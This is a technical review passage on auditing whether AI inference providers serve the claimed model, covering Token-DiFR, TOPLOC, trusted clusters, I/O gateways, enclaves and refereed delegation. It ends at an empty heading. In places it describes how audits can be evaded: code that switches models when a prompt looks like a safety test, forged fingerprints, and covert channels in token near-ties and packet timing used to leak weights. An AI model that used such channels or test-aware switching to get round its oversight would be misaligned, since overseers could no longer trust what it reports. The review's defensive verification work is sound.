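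The provider can remove the noise by using batch-invariant kernels, but it then has to adapt its software for each model and type of GPU, accept some loss of speed and keep its settings fixed. Gond and colleagues reduce the slowdown by making only selected requests deterministic, but surprise spot checks require every response to be deterministic. When Xin and colleagues tested the method that way, it was about four to five times slower than their own. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) goes further and rewrites the model in whole-number arithmetic, where the order of additions makes no difference. Removing the noise also removes evidence, because, as Cankaya notes, nobody can tell from a batch-invariant result how many other requests the server was processing. This evidence is sometimes missing with ordinary software too. In Cankaya's tests, batch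 size stopped affecting the prefill results once texts were longer than about 4,000 tokens.

To let an auditor reproduce the noise, the provider can keep its fast kernels but must avoid the few that add numbers in an unpredictable order. It also has to log the batch size at every step, commit to that log before the auditor draws a sample, and hand over every version of its serving software. If the company wrote its own kernels, that software may be a trade secret almost as valuable as the weights.

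## What can an auditor who holds the weights learn by rerunning a sample?

An auditor with a copy of the weights can rerun a sample of the provider's replies, but must allow for rounding differences and the randomness of sampling. How much the auditor learns depends on what the provider supplies besides the text. Knowing the sampling seed removes nearly all the randomness, and a compressed record of the model's internal values lets the auditor detect small errors within a few tokens. Text alone is the weakest evidence, but the auditor can collect it without the provider's help.

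### Tests that use only the text

Two replies from the same model to the same prompt usually differ, so an auditor with nothing but text has to compare many replies at once. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin treat this as a comparison of two samples. The auditor sends the same prompts to the provider and to its own copy of the model. For each pair of replies to a prompt, it counts the positions where both have the same token. If the provider runs the claimed model, replies from different sources should agree about as often as replies from the same source. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, measures any shortfall:

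MMD² = *A*(provider, provider) + *A*(auditor, auditor) − 2*A*(provider, auditor)

*A* is the average number of matching positions. To see how large *A* could be by chance, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the replies between the two samples and recalculates it. *One Token Is Enough* cites Gao and colleagues' finding that 11 of 31 commercial services for Llama models did not match the published weights. Zhang and colleagues ran the same test on three of the unofficial resellers in their study, using the official services as the reference. The test flagged GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini at one reseller, but Zhang and colleagues warn that passing it does not certify that a service is faithful.

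*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), by Zhu, Ye and colleagues, describes a test in which the auditor asks the provider for only one reply per prompt, so the audit looks like ordinary traffic. For each prompt, the auditor generates many more replies, typically 100, with its own copy of the model. It scores every reply by how highly its copy ranks the tokens in it, then notes where the provider's reply falls among its own. If both run the same model, every position is equally likely. If the provider's replies cluster at one end over many prompts, that suggests it is running a different model.

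Cai and colleagues tested text-based methods against providers that try to avoid detection. One kind of text classifier can tell different models apart about 98% of the time. When they trained it to distinguish 8-bit versions of four models from the originals, its accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than guessing. Benchmark scores also differed little between versions. For example, Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% on a general knowledge test at full precision and 77.84% in 8-bit form.

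They also measured the power of the model equality test, meaning the probability that it flags a dishonest provider, with its false alarm rate set at 5%. For the smaller models, its power against 8-bit versions was usually close to 5% as well, so it flagged dishonest providers hardly more often than honest ones. It worked better on 70-billion-weight Llama models, but its power fell back to about 5% when the provider used the 8-bit version for only one reply in five.

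In the later conference version of the paper, Cai and colleagues call software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable". They say that text tests need many queries and miss subtle substitutions, and that rounding differences defeat comparisons of token probabilities.

### Newer text tests

Several tests from 2026 are much cheaper. *One Token Is Enough* relies on language models being bad at choosing at random. Asked 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max gave 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 gave 47 most often. The test uses ten such questions in four languages and compares the distribution of answers with a reference. With all 40 combinations of question and language, 7.3% of genuine models failed and 7.3% of impostors passed. With eight combinations, or about 120 one-token queries, both error rates were 10.6%. Collecting the data for all 165 models cost $34.44.

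The substitutes in those trials were other models, however, so the error rates do not show whether the test can detect a quantized copy of the right one. Results across providers suggest that this would be hard, because the test would have to distinguish the effect of quantization from other differences between providers. On a scale where two samples from the same model typically differed by 0.14 and samples from different models by 0.46, the same model at two providers differed by 0.23.

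*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a far more sensitive test. It finds prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token, then requests one token at temperature zero. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, so a prompt that used to produce both tokens now produces only one. Each check takes 15 queries, three for each of five prompts. The test's AUC was 0.87 even for models altered by a single step of further training. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen altered model scores higher than a randomly chosen unaltered one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Over 23 days, the test found lasting changes at eight of 53 commercial services, and one provider's public changelog confirmed a switch to a different model.

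This test compares a service with its own earlier behavior, so it can't detect a provider that served the wrong model from the start. Comparing the service with the auditor's copy instead would be risky, because the exact ties result partly from rounding, which may differ on the auditor's hardware.

The choice of prompt also affects how easily an auditor can detect quantization. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and Qin replaced a very small Qwen model (0.6 billion weights) with its 4-bit version. On a prompt that allowed many different answers, their test flagged 42% of the substituted replies. If the provider substitutes 10% of its replies, each query then has a 4.2% chance of exposing it, and about 72 queries give 95% confidence. On a prompt with few plausible answers, the test flagged only 6% of substituted replies, barely more than the false alarm rate of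 about 5%. The researchers say that detection depends on both the prompt and the model.

An auditor with the weights can get more from the same text. In *API-TAIL* (2026), Mei, Tian and colleagues run each reply through the claimed model and measure how surprising its tokens are:

*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √(Σ*σ*²)

At each position, *s* is the surprise of the returned token (minus the logarithm of its probability), and *H* and *σ*² are the mean and variance of the surprise under the model's distribution. A typical reply has a *z* near zero. Honest providers may use different temperatures or add a hidden prompt, but this shifts the *z* values of all their replies together. The auditor therefore finds the temperature that brings the *z* values closest to zero overall, counts the replies whose *z* is still above 3, and flags the provider if there are more than honest set-ups produce.

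With 200 requests, this test wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. In 13 of 16 experiments, it had at least a 69% chance of catching a provider that substituted another model for 10% of replies. Each audit incurred less than $0.16 in charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. The two older tests never caught the main substitutes when calibrated on the same honest set-ups. However, in one experiment with long replies, the newer test almost never caught a previous release of the same model, even when that release produced a quarter of the replies.

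Cai and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic about providers that substitute a different model, but their conclusion mostly holds for quantization. *API-TAIL* counts 8-bit and 4-bit weights among the legitimate set-ups, and services that used a 4-bit format nearly always passed when replies were short.

### How Token-DiFR works

Text-only tests lose information because many different replies are plausible. If the auditor knows the seed, only one token at each position is correct, apart from near-ties. Karvonen and colleagues use this in a method called Token-DiFR, short for "token divergence from reference". It works as follows:

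1. The provider generates a reply using a seed that the auditor knows, such as one that the customer sent with the request.
2. The auditor runs the prompt and the finished reply through its own copy in one prefill pass. This gives it the logits at every position, each calculated from the provider's own earlier tokens.
3. The auditor uses the seed to recreate the random noise, multiplies it by the temperature and adds it to the logits. The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, which has a useful property: the token with the highest total is a correctly random draw from the model's probabilities.
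4. The auditor notes which token has the highest total. The score is the gap between that total and the total of the token in the provider's reply.
5. The auditor averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold.

Let *ℓ* be a token's logit, *g* its noise and *T* the temperature. If the auditor's copy would have chosen token *a* and the provider returned token *p*, then

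score = (*ℓ*ₐ + *T* × *g*ₐ) − (*ℓ*ₚ + *T* × *g*ₚ)

The score is zero if the two tokens match. It would be infinite if the provider returned a token that the auditor's copy had excluded as too unlikely before the draw, so the auditor caps all scores.

Suppose the provider returned "The cat slept" at temperature 1. The table uses invented numbers and shows only the strongest alternative at each position.

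| Provider's token: logit + noise | Strongest rival: logit + noise | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "The": 5.00 + 0.30 = 5.30 | "A": 4.10 + 0.60 = 4.70 | 0 |
| "cat": 3.20 + 1.10 = 4.30 | "dog": 3.92 + 0.40 = 4.32 | 0.02 |
| "slept": 2.00 + 0.20 = 2.20 | "sat": 3.10 + 0.50 = 3.60 | 1.40 |

With the noise generated from the seed, the auditor's copy of the model also produces "The". It produces "dog" where the provider reported "cat", but by a margin small enough that rounding could explain the difference. It then produces "sat" where the provider reported "slept", and rounding is an unlikely explanation for that. Without the seed, "slept" would not look wrong, because the model gives it a third of the probability of "sat".

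The average score is 0.47, but three tokens are far too few for a verdict. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B, gaps of 1.4 or more occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 tokens from honest runs and fewer than one in 100 from runs with 4-bit weights. Over hundreds of thousands of tokens, the average score was less than 0.005 for honest runs, 0.04 for 4-bit weights and 0.51 for a wrong seed.

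To set the threshold, the auditor runs the claimed model on trusted machines in every set-up it is willing to accept, and scores the results the same way. It then picks a value that honest batches of tokens rarely exceed.

### What Token-DiFR detected

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is a mixture of experts. They ran each model in nine configurations, with 2,000 prompts and up to about a million output tokens per configuration. The reference configuration used vLLM on an H200 GPU with 16-bit numbers at temperature 1. Four others were honest variations that used a different type of GPU, four GPUs instead of one, both of these changes, or different serving software. The remaining four each had one fault:

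- The weights were in a 4-bit format.
- The attention cache, where the software keeps values from earlier tokens, was in an 8-bit format (FP8).
- The temperature was 1.1 instead of 1.
- The seed was wrong.

They used half of the tokens to set thresholds and the other half to test them.

The mixture-of-experts model had a lower match rate than the overall figure of more than 98%. Its rate was 97% when one A100 GPU generated the text and an H200 checked it, and 95% with the different serving software. With 4-bit weights, 92% to 93% of tokens matched across the three models. Even with a wrong seed, 76% of Llama's tokens were the same, because the model gave them such high probabilities that the noise made no difference.

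For the two smaller models, detecting 4-bit weights took a few hundred tokens, and detecting an FP8 cache took about 1,000 to 5,000. The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B when the researchers accepted several hardware set-ups as honest. The values are AUCs for false alarm rates of up to 1%, scaled so that 0.5 is again no better than chance.

| Tokens per check | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | FP8 cache | Temperature 1.1 |
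|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The paper's headline result is an AUC above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, but AUC averages detection over all false alarm rates. An auditor that wants few false alarms needs closer to 1,000 tokens for this model.

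Differences between honest runs on different GPUs completely hid the temperature change. When the auditor used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even this change. The table leaves out honest runs on different serving software, which differed from the reference about as much as runs with an FP8 cache did. The auditor has to decide whether to accept set-ups like that, and accepting more of them reduces what it can detect.

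The best way to combine the scores depends on the fault. The researchers also simulated a bug that made the software pick at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, averaging the scores failed to detect the bug, but using only the most extreme scores detected it within 10,000 tokens.

Cross-entropy, a simpler score that needs no seed, is the average surprise of the provider's tokens under the auditor's copy of the model. It needs five to ten times as many tokens as Token-DiFR to detect quantization, but it caught the temperature change that Token-DiFR missed on mixed hardware. A provider can easily evade it by lowering the temperature, which makes replies less surprising and so offsets the slight increase in surprise from quantization. When the researchers adjusted the temperature of a quantized Llama model until its average score matched the genuine model's,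 cross-entropy did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still worked well.

Averaging scores over many replies can hide a provider that cheats only sometimes. If one reply in ten comes from a 4-bit copy, the average score rises a tenth as much as it would if every reply did. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of tokens, so the auditor would need roughly 100 times as many tokens to detect the smaller rise. The auditor does better to score each reply separately and count the failures. This can detect 4-bit weights if replies run to several hundred tokens, but to detect an FP8 cache, each reply would have to be thousands of tokens long.

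### Checks without the provider's help

At temperature zero, the noise disappears and the provider should always return the token with the highest logit. An auditor can then use Token-DiFR without a seed on any service that offers an open-weight model. Cai and colleagues found that replies at temperature zero never exactly matched those from their own copy of the model across 100 prompts, and concluded that exact matching was unreliable. They compared whole replies, whereas Token-DiFR checks each token separately.

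In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues checked five public services for Llama 3.1 8B in this way, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's score was close to that of their 16-bit reference. Silicon Flow's was close to that of an 8-bit version, which it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra scored higher. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older conversation format and system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. As with Kimi K2, a high score showed that something differed from the reference but did not identify what.

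A dishonest provider could run the genuine model only for requests at temperature zero. To check ordinary traffic, the auditor needs the provider to accept a seed with each request and disclose how it turns the seed into noise. This code is usually a few dozen lines long, and vLLM's is public. If the provider keeps its logs, the auditor can also check past requests.

Many providers speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or replaces them. Karvonen and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a version of their check for one form of speculative decoding. The provider would have to record whether each token was an accepted draft, a replacement or an extra token from the large model, and the auditor would need both models.

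### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

By comparing the provider's internal model values, called activations, with its own, an auditor can detect small calculation errors that don't change the output token. Sending every activation would take too much data, since the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B alone produces 4,096 numbers per token, or about 8 kilobytes. The provider can instead send a compressed record of the activations, called an activation fingerprint.

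*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records the 128 largest values in the final layer, once for the prompt and then every 32 tokens. It uses the largest values because rounding affects them less. In 2,000 replies, the exponents of these 128 values matched in 99.5% of cases after 2,048 tokens, compared with 91.5% for all 4,096 values.

To save space, the provider stores a polynomial instead of a list of the 128 values' positions. The polynomial gives the right value at each recorded position, and the provider calculates it in whole-number arithmetic so that it adds no rounding. It has 128 coefficients of two bytes each, and the complete fingerprint takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or about 8 bytes per token. The auditor reruns the text in one prefill pass, finds its own 128 largest values and checks them against the polynomial. If the auditor looks up a position that the provider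 did not record, the polynomial gives an arbitrary number, which usually won't match the auditor's value.

The auditor rejects the fingerprint if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the remaining digits differ too much on average.

| What the provider did | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Ran the right model on other GPUs or with other attention software | at most 28 |
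| Added a short hidden instruction to praise tacos | at least 67 |
| Added a hidden instruction to avoid the topics of homelessness and poverty | at least 74 |
| Added a hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | at least 95 |
| Ran a different model | at least 125 |

Ong and colleagues had no false alarms or misses in these tests. TOPLOC is already in use. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained with the help of computers that its developers did not control. Those computers sent TOPLOC fingerprints with the text they generated, and the developers' software checked some or all of the batches and penalised invalid ones.

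TOPLOC is less reliable at detecting small changes in number format. Ong and colleagues found only a narrow margin between 16-bit and 8-bit calculations, and suggest that the auditor might need the same hardware and attention software to distinguish them. Karvonen and colleagues say that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models fails to detect quantization.

Their own fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, instead uses a random projection to reduce thousands of activations to a few numbers, each a random weighted sum of all the activations. The provider and the auditor generate the same projection from a shared random seed. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, such projections roughly preserve distances, so if two sets of activations are close, their fingerprints should be too. The auditor measures the distance between the provider's fingerprint and its own.

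On Qwen3-30B-A3B, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999, and four were enough even at a false alarm rate of 1%. Detecting an FP8 cache took up to 16 to 20 tokens, compared with thousands for Token-DiFR. The next table shows how much data each kind of fingerprint needed to detect an FP8 cache with an AUC of 0.999. For this comparison, the researchers tuned both methods and replaced TOPLOC's fixed thresholds with trained ones.

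| Model and hardware | Activation-DiFR, bytes per token | TOPLOC, bytes per token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, both on H200 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, both on H200 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, provider on A100, auditor on H200 | 7.25 | 32 |

Even 32 bytes per token is little data. The greater obstacle for either method is that the provider has to change its serving software to save the fingerprints. Token-DiFR avoids this because it needs only the tokens.

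### Consistent with the model, or generated by it

A fingerprint shows that the claimed model produces certain internal values when it processes a text, but not that the model generated the text. A provider could write a reply by hand, run it through the claimed model in one prefill pass and record a perfect fingerprint. It could also insert an advertisement into a genuine reply and fingerprint the result. TOPLOC catches a hidden instruction to advertise supplements because the auditor reruns the reply without that instruction, but it would not catch a provider that inserted the advertisement after generating the reply and before fingerprinting it.

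Karvonen and colleagues' results show the same limitation. At a false alarm rate of up to 1%, Activation-DiFR did no better than chance at detecting a wrong seed or a changed temperature. These faults change only which tokens the provider chooses, and the activations are still correct for those tokens.

A provider could also save money by writing its replies with a small model and running the large one only in prefill, to produce the fingerprints. Because prefill is faster than generation, this would take a third to a fifth of the large model's usual computing time. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC can't detect this. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a provider would gain nothing by forging fingerprints, because it would have to run the correct model anyway, with all the computing and memory that requires. That is true of memory but not of computing time.

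Token-DiFR closes this gap because it checks each choice of token against the seed. A small model or a person would often choose different tokens. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend both methods where the auditor needs high confidence. *INTELLECT-2* likewise adds separate checks on sampling to its fingerprints.

### Measured error rates are not proven limits

These experiments measure how often a false claim passes when the provider has made a particular change, such as using 4-bit weights or a wrong seed. They do not establish a soundness error, which would have to cover every possible false claim. A provider can make a change that nobody has tested, and there is no proof that rerunning the sample would catch it.

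Several of these tests have known or suspected weaknesses of this kind. A provider can defeat the cross-entropy test by adjusting the temperature, and can defeat checks that don't use a seed by running the genuine model only at temperature zero. Zhu and colleagues have not tested their rank-based method against a provider that knows how it works. Such a provider could use the genuine model for prompts that would expose the substitution. Ong and colleagues worry that someone could train a small model to imitate the large one's final layer, although they doubt it could do so without being about as capable as the large one. They also expect slight further training and minor changes to the prompt to be much harder to detect than the changes they tested.

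Ong and colleagues point out that a customer might search for prompts that produce unusually large rounding errors and make an honest provider fail the check. The false alarm rates in these papers come from ordinary prompts, so they don't cover this case.

A false alarm rate of 1%, which Karvonen and colleagues use in most of their comparisons, is too high for a large audit. The auditor can set a stricter threshold and use more tokens per check, or accept that some checks will fail.

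These limits matter less with a careless or profit-seeking provider than with one determined to deceive. Bugs aren't designed to evade the audit, and most ways to save money change many tokens in the same direction, which an average detects best. But any tolerance leaves a deceptive provider some room for undeclared behaviour. An auditor can reduce that room by copying the provider's set-up. When Karvonen and colleagues reran Qwen3-30B-A3B on the same type of GPU with the same software, about 99.9% of tokens matched, compared with 97% when the text came from an A100.

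## Who can rerun a model whose weights are secret?

Rerunning a model requires its weights, the full input and the sampling seed, but the provider of a closed model will not publish its weights or hidden system prompt. Guo and colleagues add that an audit should not reveal the model's architecture or internal values. Customers' prompts may also contain secrets, such as medical records or classified documents.

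A rerun is still possible if both sides trust the place or the machine where it happens. Researchers have proposed several arrangements, which differ in whom the auditor must trust and who gets to hold the weights. (Zero-knowledge proofs avoid both questions but take far more computing.)

| Arrangement | What the auditor must trust | Who holds the weights | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
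| Rerun in a jointly guarded facility | Its own computers inside the facility | The provider and the facility | Proposal |
| Gateway that records a data centre's traffic | Its own recording chip, and the physical isolation of the data centre | The provider, though a later rerun needs a facility | Detailed design |
| Attestation by the chips that run the model | The chips' maker | The provider | On the market; tested with 8 billion weights |
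| Rerun of a few layers inside a secure processor | The processor's maker | The provider | Prototype; tested with 8 and 14 billion weights |
| Several providers and a referee | At least one of the providers | Every provider and the referee | Prototype; tested with up to 8 billion weights |
| Network of nodes with money at stake | A majority of all the checking nodes | The nodes, in slices | Prototype |

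### A facility guarded by both sides

Baker and colleagues propose small "trusted clusters" for reruns. The auditor supplies, secures and operates the computers, so it can trust the results. The provider controls everything around them, and keeps the weights inside by limiting what the cluster can send out, supervising its use and checking people as they leave. Blocking radio signals may require a metal enclosure around the whole room.

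Once the provider has committed to its records and the auditor has drawn a random sample, an audit of a language model service would go roughly as follows:

1. The provider brings the sampled prompts, replies and seeds into the facility, along with the weights and the serving code.
2. The auditor's computers rerun the requests and compare the results with the records.
3. Only the verdict leaves the room.

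A matching rerun shows that the declared program produces the declared results, which Baker and colleagues call faithfulness. They point out that this isn't enough, because a provider could submit code that switches to a safer model whenever a prompt looks like a safety test, and rerunning that code would reproduce every reply. The auditor must therefore also examine the code, for example by requiring it to have a standard structure or by having another AI model inspect it. This inspection is easier than finding every hidden trigger, because the auditor only has to notice triggers that fire on the sampled prompts. These checks are rules of thumb, and Baker and colleagues accept that someone may find a way around them.

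The provider also has to keep the prompts, although some AI companies let customers opt out of data storage. Baker and colleagues suggest deleting records after a few days, letting large customers hold their own records, and exempting small customers. The exemption would leave a gap, because a small customer might not notice if the provider ran a somewhat smaller model on its data. Storage costs about 0.01% as much as running the model.

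### Work that the provider does not declare

Baker and colleagues would look for work missing from the provider's records by measuring how much computing a data centre does and checking that the declared work accounts for nearly all of it. Power meters could supply the measurements, but power draw does not translate simply into a number of operations. A chip may do less than 1% of the useful work it is capable of or around 90%, depending on the task and the software.

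A provider could also hide undeclared computing by overstating its declared work. It could claim to have run the same request more often than it did, or pad its code with operations it never carries out. The auditor could look for duplicates and insist on reproducing the model's internal values, but Baker and colleagues expect padded code to be the hardest to catch. They think measurements from outside the chips suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing.

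Network taps, which copy data as it passes between chips or servers, would give more detail. The auditor would log random samples of this traffic, including the small programs sent to the GPUs. In a secure facility, it would rerun some of those programs to confirm that they do what the provider says, then check that the whole log fits the declared workload. Baker and colleagues list this last check as an unsolved problem.

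The amount of data is another difficulty. A link between servers can carry about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Links between chips carry roughly ten times as much, and engineers would have to redesign proprietary hardware to tap them. Taps between servers are easier to install but don't capture what happens inside each server.

None of these measures covers a data centre that the auditor doesn't know about. To find one, Baker and colleagues would track chips from the factory onwards and rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies, which need little new technology. How well these work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

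### Recording everything that enters or leaves

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose moving the taps to the edge of the data centre. All traffic to and from the outside world would pass through a gateway that hashes its contents and sends the hashes to the auditor, while the provider keeps the data. The auditor could later pick any hash, demand the corresponding data and have a secure facility rerun the computation.

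The gateway must also stop the provider from hiding messages in parts of the traffic that a rerun cannot check. Packet headers contain some arbitrary numbers, which a provider could choose to encode a message, so the gateway replaces them with random ones. To prevent either side from picking the replacements, a device belonging to each side commits to a random number, both devices reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them. The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the provider could encode a message in the gaps between packets.

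This design makes it hard to get the results of undeclared work out of the data centre, but it does not stop the work itself. If a provider secretly trained a model, for example, the weights would have to leave through the gateway, and the provider would have to explain the traffic.

The main leak is through the model's replies. If the auditor's reruns tolerate rounding differences, the provider can hide about 0.1 bits in each token by choosing between near-ties. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would leak in under three days. Bit-exact reruns or emulation would close this channel. A provider could also fake hardware failures and encode data in the moment at which each reply breaks off, but this would carry only about one kilobit a day, which is too little for a model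 but enough for a short answer.

Cankaya and colleagues have not built the gateway, but they estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. They note that financial regulators and military networks already use similar components. The design assumes that data can leave only through the gateway, so somebody would have to rule out radio signals, messages sent along power lines and signals carried by heat.

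### Can rivals trust the same machine?

Two rivals may never agree on a machine that both can trust, because a chip's designer or manufacturer can hide a flaw in it, and neither side can repair the chip afterwards. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of ways to verify chip production, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

The gateway is designed so that the auditor and the provider don't have to trust the same processor. The auditor relies on its own chip to compute the hashes. The provider doesn't have to trust that chip, because a passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light, gives the provider a copy of everything the chip sends. The provider can then recompute the hashes and confirm that the chip sent nothing else. The auditor uses another splitter to check that the provider has not altered the hashes on the way.

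This answers the objection for recording traffic, where each side can check the other's work. Rerunning the model is harder because some machine has to hold the weights. In Baker and colleagues' facility, the auditor guards the results and the provider guards the exits. They admit that someone could bribe a guard, but say that providers already run this risk in their own data centres. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because an ordinary data centre doesn't contain a rival's computers.

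The auditor may need the same type of chip as the provider to get matching numbers, and those chips might contain a hidden flaw that favours the provider. Cankaya and colleagues suggest using them anyway and controlling everything that goes in and out with taps, or emulating them on other hardware. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed building trusted clusters as future work. It is plausible that rivals could share such a cluster, but the argument relies on designs and on experience from nuclear inspections, where the host's staff accompany the inspectors.

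### Hardware that attests to its software

Some chips can produce signed evidence, called an attestation, of the software they run. They contain a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which other software on the same machine cannot read or change. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software loaded into it and signs the hash with a private key. The chip also signs a fresh random number from the auditor, so the provider can't reuse an old signature. The auditor checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the hash matches the one it expects. If the software also hashes the weights as it loads them, the attestation covers the model too.

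Nobody reruns the model here, so rounding differences don't matter, and the evidence can cover every response instead of a sample. But the auditor needs to know what software the expected hash stands for, so Cai and colleagues call for open-source serving software and a reliable way to check model hashes. If a provider keeps its serving code secret, someone trusted would need to inspect it.

Cai and colleagues measured how much the enclave slowed Llama 3 8B on a single H100 GPU. With 64 requests at once, it reduced output by 2.9%, from 971 to 943 tokens a second. With one request, it reduced output by about 15%, from 117 to 99 tokens a second. The wait for the first token grew by 9% to 16%. The small loss at 64 requests matters most to a busy provider. But large models run on many GPUs, often in several machines, and the tests did not cover such setups.

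Attestation moves the auditor's trust from the provider to the chip's maker, and chip security has a mixed record. Baker and colleagues give several examples:

- In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification.
- Researchers have found many vulnerabilities in SGX, Intel's enclave technology from 2015.
- Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's enclaves and related security hardware.
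- NVIDIA is among the companies whose chips have had flaws in secure boot, the feature that lets a chip start only approved software.

Some attacks use side channels, which are information that a chip leaks while it runs. For example, the time it takes to fetch data can indicate what it has recently stored. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) names such timing attacks as a reason not to rely on enclaves. An outsider might use them to steal a model. In an audit, the greater danger is that the provider could extract the chip's signing key and use it to sign a statement about software that never ran.

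The provider is also unusually well placed to attack the chips, because they are in its building. Inspectors could watch them with tamper-evident cameras, but that brings back much of the work of guarding a facility. The usual remedy for a flaw in the hardware itself is to replace the chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s, about as many data-centre GPUs as NVIDIA shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion. In an agreement between the United States and China, one side may also not trust the company that designed the chips.

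Enclaves could also help detect undeclared work. Baker and colleagues describe chips that sign a certificate for each job and keep a count the provider cannot reset, so a missing certificate would be noticeable. Developers have released a limited version of such certificates, but not the complete system.

### Rerunning a few layers at a time

AFTUNE, the system in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, uses an enclave only for the audit. The provider serves the model on ordinary GPUs, and the enclave is in a standard processor. In the tests it had 16 gigabytes of memory, too little for a large model, so AFTUNE divides the model into blocks of consecutive layers and reruns one block at a time:

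1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights before it starts serving.
2. For each request, it saves the internal values at the boundaries between blocks and sends the client their hashes.
3. The client picks a block after it has received the hashes.
4. The enclave loads that block's weights and saved input, and checks both against the hashes.
5. It reruns the block and compares the output with the saved values, allowing for rounding.
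6. The client learns only whether the block passed.

Each block's saved output is the next block's input, so if every block passes, the checks cover the whole computation from the client's prompt to the model's result. If the client checks only some blocks, it will still catch a provider that used the wrong model throughout, but a single check has a seven in eight chance of missing a provider that tampered with one block out of eight.

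In tests with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B, recording the values added 4% to 15% to the response time. Checking a block took 6 to 27 seconds. The provider stored 0.8 to 3.8 megabytes per request, but storage grows with the length of the text. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, the values at each saved boundary in Llama 3.1 8B would take up about 0.8 gigabytes.

Rounding is a bigger problem. In the usual 16-bit format, rounding differences between the GPU and the enclave were so large that a provider could sometimes change the model's prediction without exceeding them. Computing a suitable change while the customer waits would be difficult, but the researchers do not treat that difficulty as a guarantee. They recommend at least 32-bit numbers, which reduced the differences by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Those take twice as much memory as 16-bit numbers, and the overheads above come from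 tests that used 16 bits by default. A provider that already serves its model in 8 or 4 bits would lose much more by switching.

AFTUNE reruns the model's calculations but not the random draw of each token, so checking the draw would still require the seed and a test such as Token-DiFR. AFTUNE also relies on the enclave being secure, since a provider that can break the enclave can pass every check.

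### Providers that check one another

A client can give the same job to several providers and compare their answers instead of trusting a facility or a chip. A majority vote works only if most of the providers are honest, but refereed delegation needs just one honest provider, because a referee with little computing power can work out who is wrong when they disagree. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted refereed delegation to neural networks.

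Suppose two providers return different replies to the same prompt. Each sends the referee hashes of its intermediate results, and the referee finds the first step at which they differ. The providers then send hashes for every operation in that step, such as a single matrix multiplication, and the referee finds the first operation where these differ. If the providers disagree about which operation comes next, the referee looks it up in the model's description. If they disagree about the operation's input, the referee traces that input back to the weights or to an earlier result that both accepted. If they agree on the input but not on the output, the referee runs that operation itself. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model.

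The method requires honest providers to get identical results, because any rounding difference would look like cheating. Arun and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, that does additions in the same order on every GPU it supports. It slowed a Llama model with 1 billion weights by 58% on an A100 and by 218% on a T4, an older and smaller GPU. For Llama 3.1 8B on an A100, the slowdown was 98%. Two providers must do the work, each taking about twice as long, so together they use about four times the GPU time of an ordinary run. A client could duplicate only a random sample of requests, but the providers would still need the slower software for all of them. The library works only with 32-bit numbers and a single GPU, so it can't yet run a frontier model.

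If all the providers are dishonest and give the same wrong answer, no dispute arises and the client accepts that answer. The same could happen if they all rent the same faulty data centre. Arun and colleagues say the method needs a large group of providers who are unlikely to collude or fail together.

The greater difficulty with a closed model is that every provider needs the weights, and the referee has them too. A developer is unlikely to share them with competitors just to be checked. Refereed delegation could still be useful inside a jointly guarded facility. If the auditor's rerun gave a different result and the provider blamed the auditor's computers, a referee could settle the dispute by checking one operation, and would need to see only the small part of the weights that operation uses.

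### Networks with money at stake

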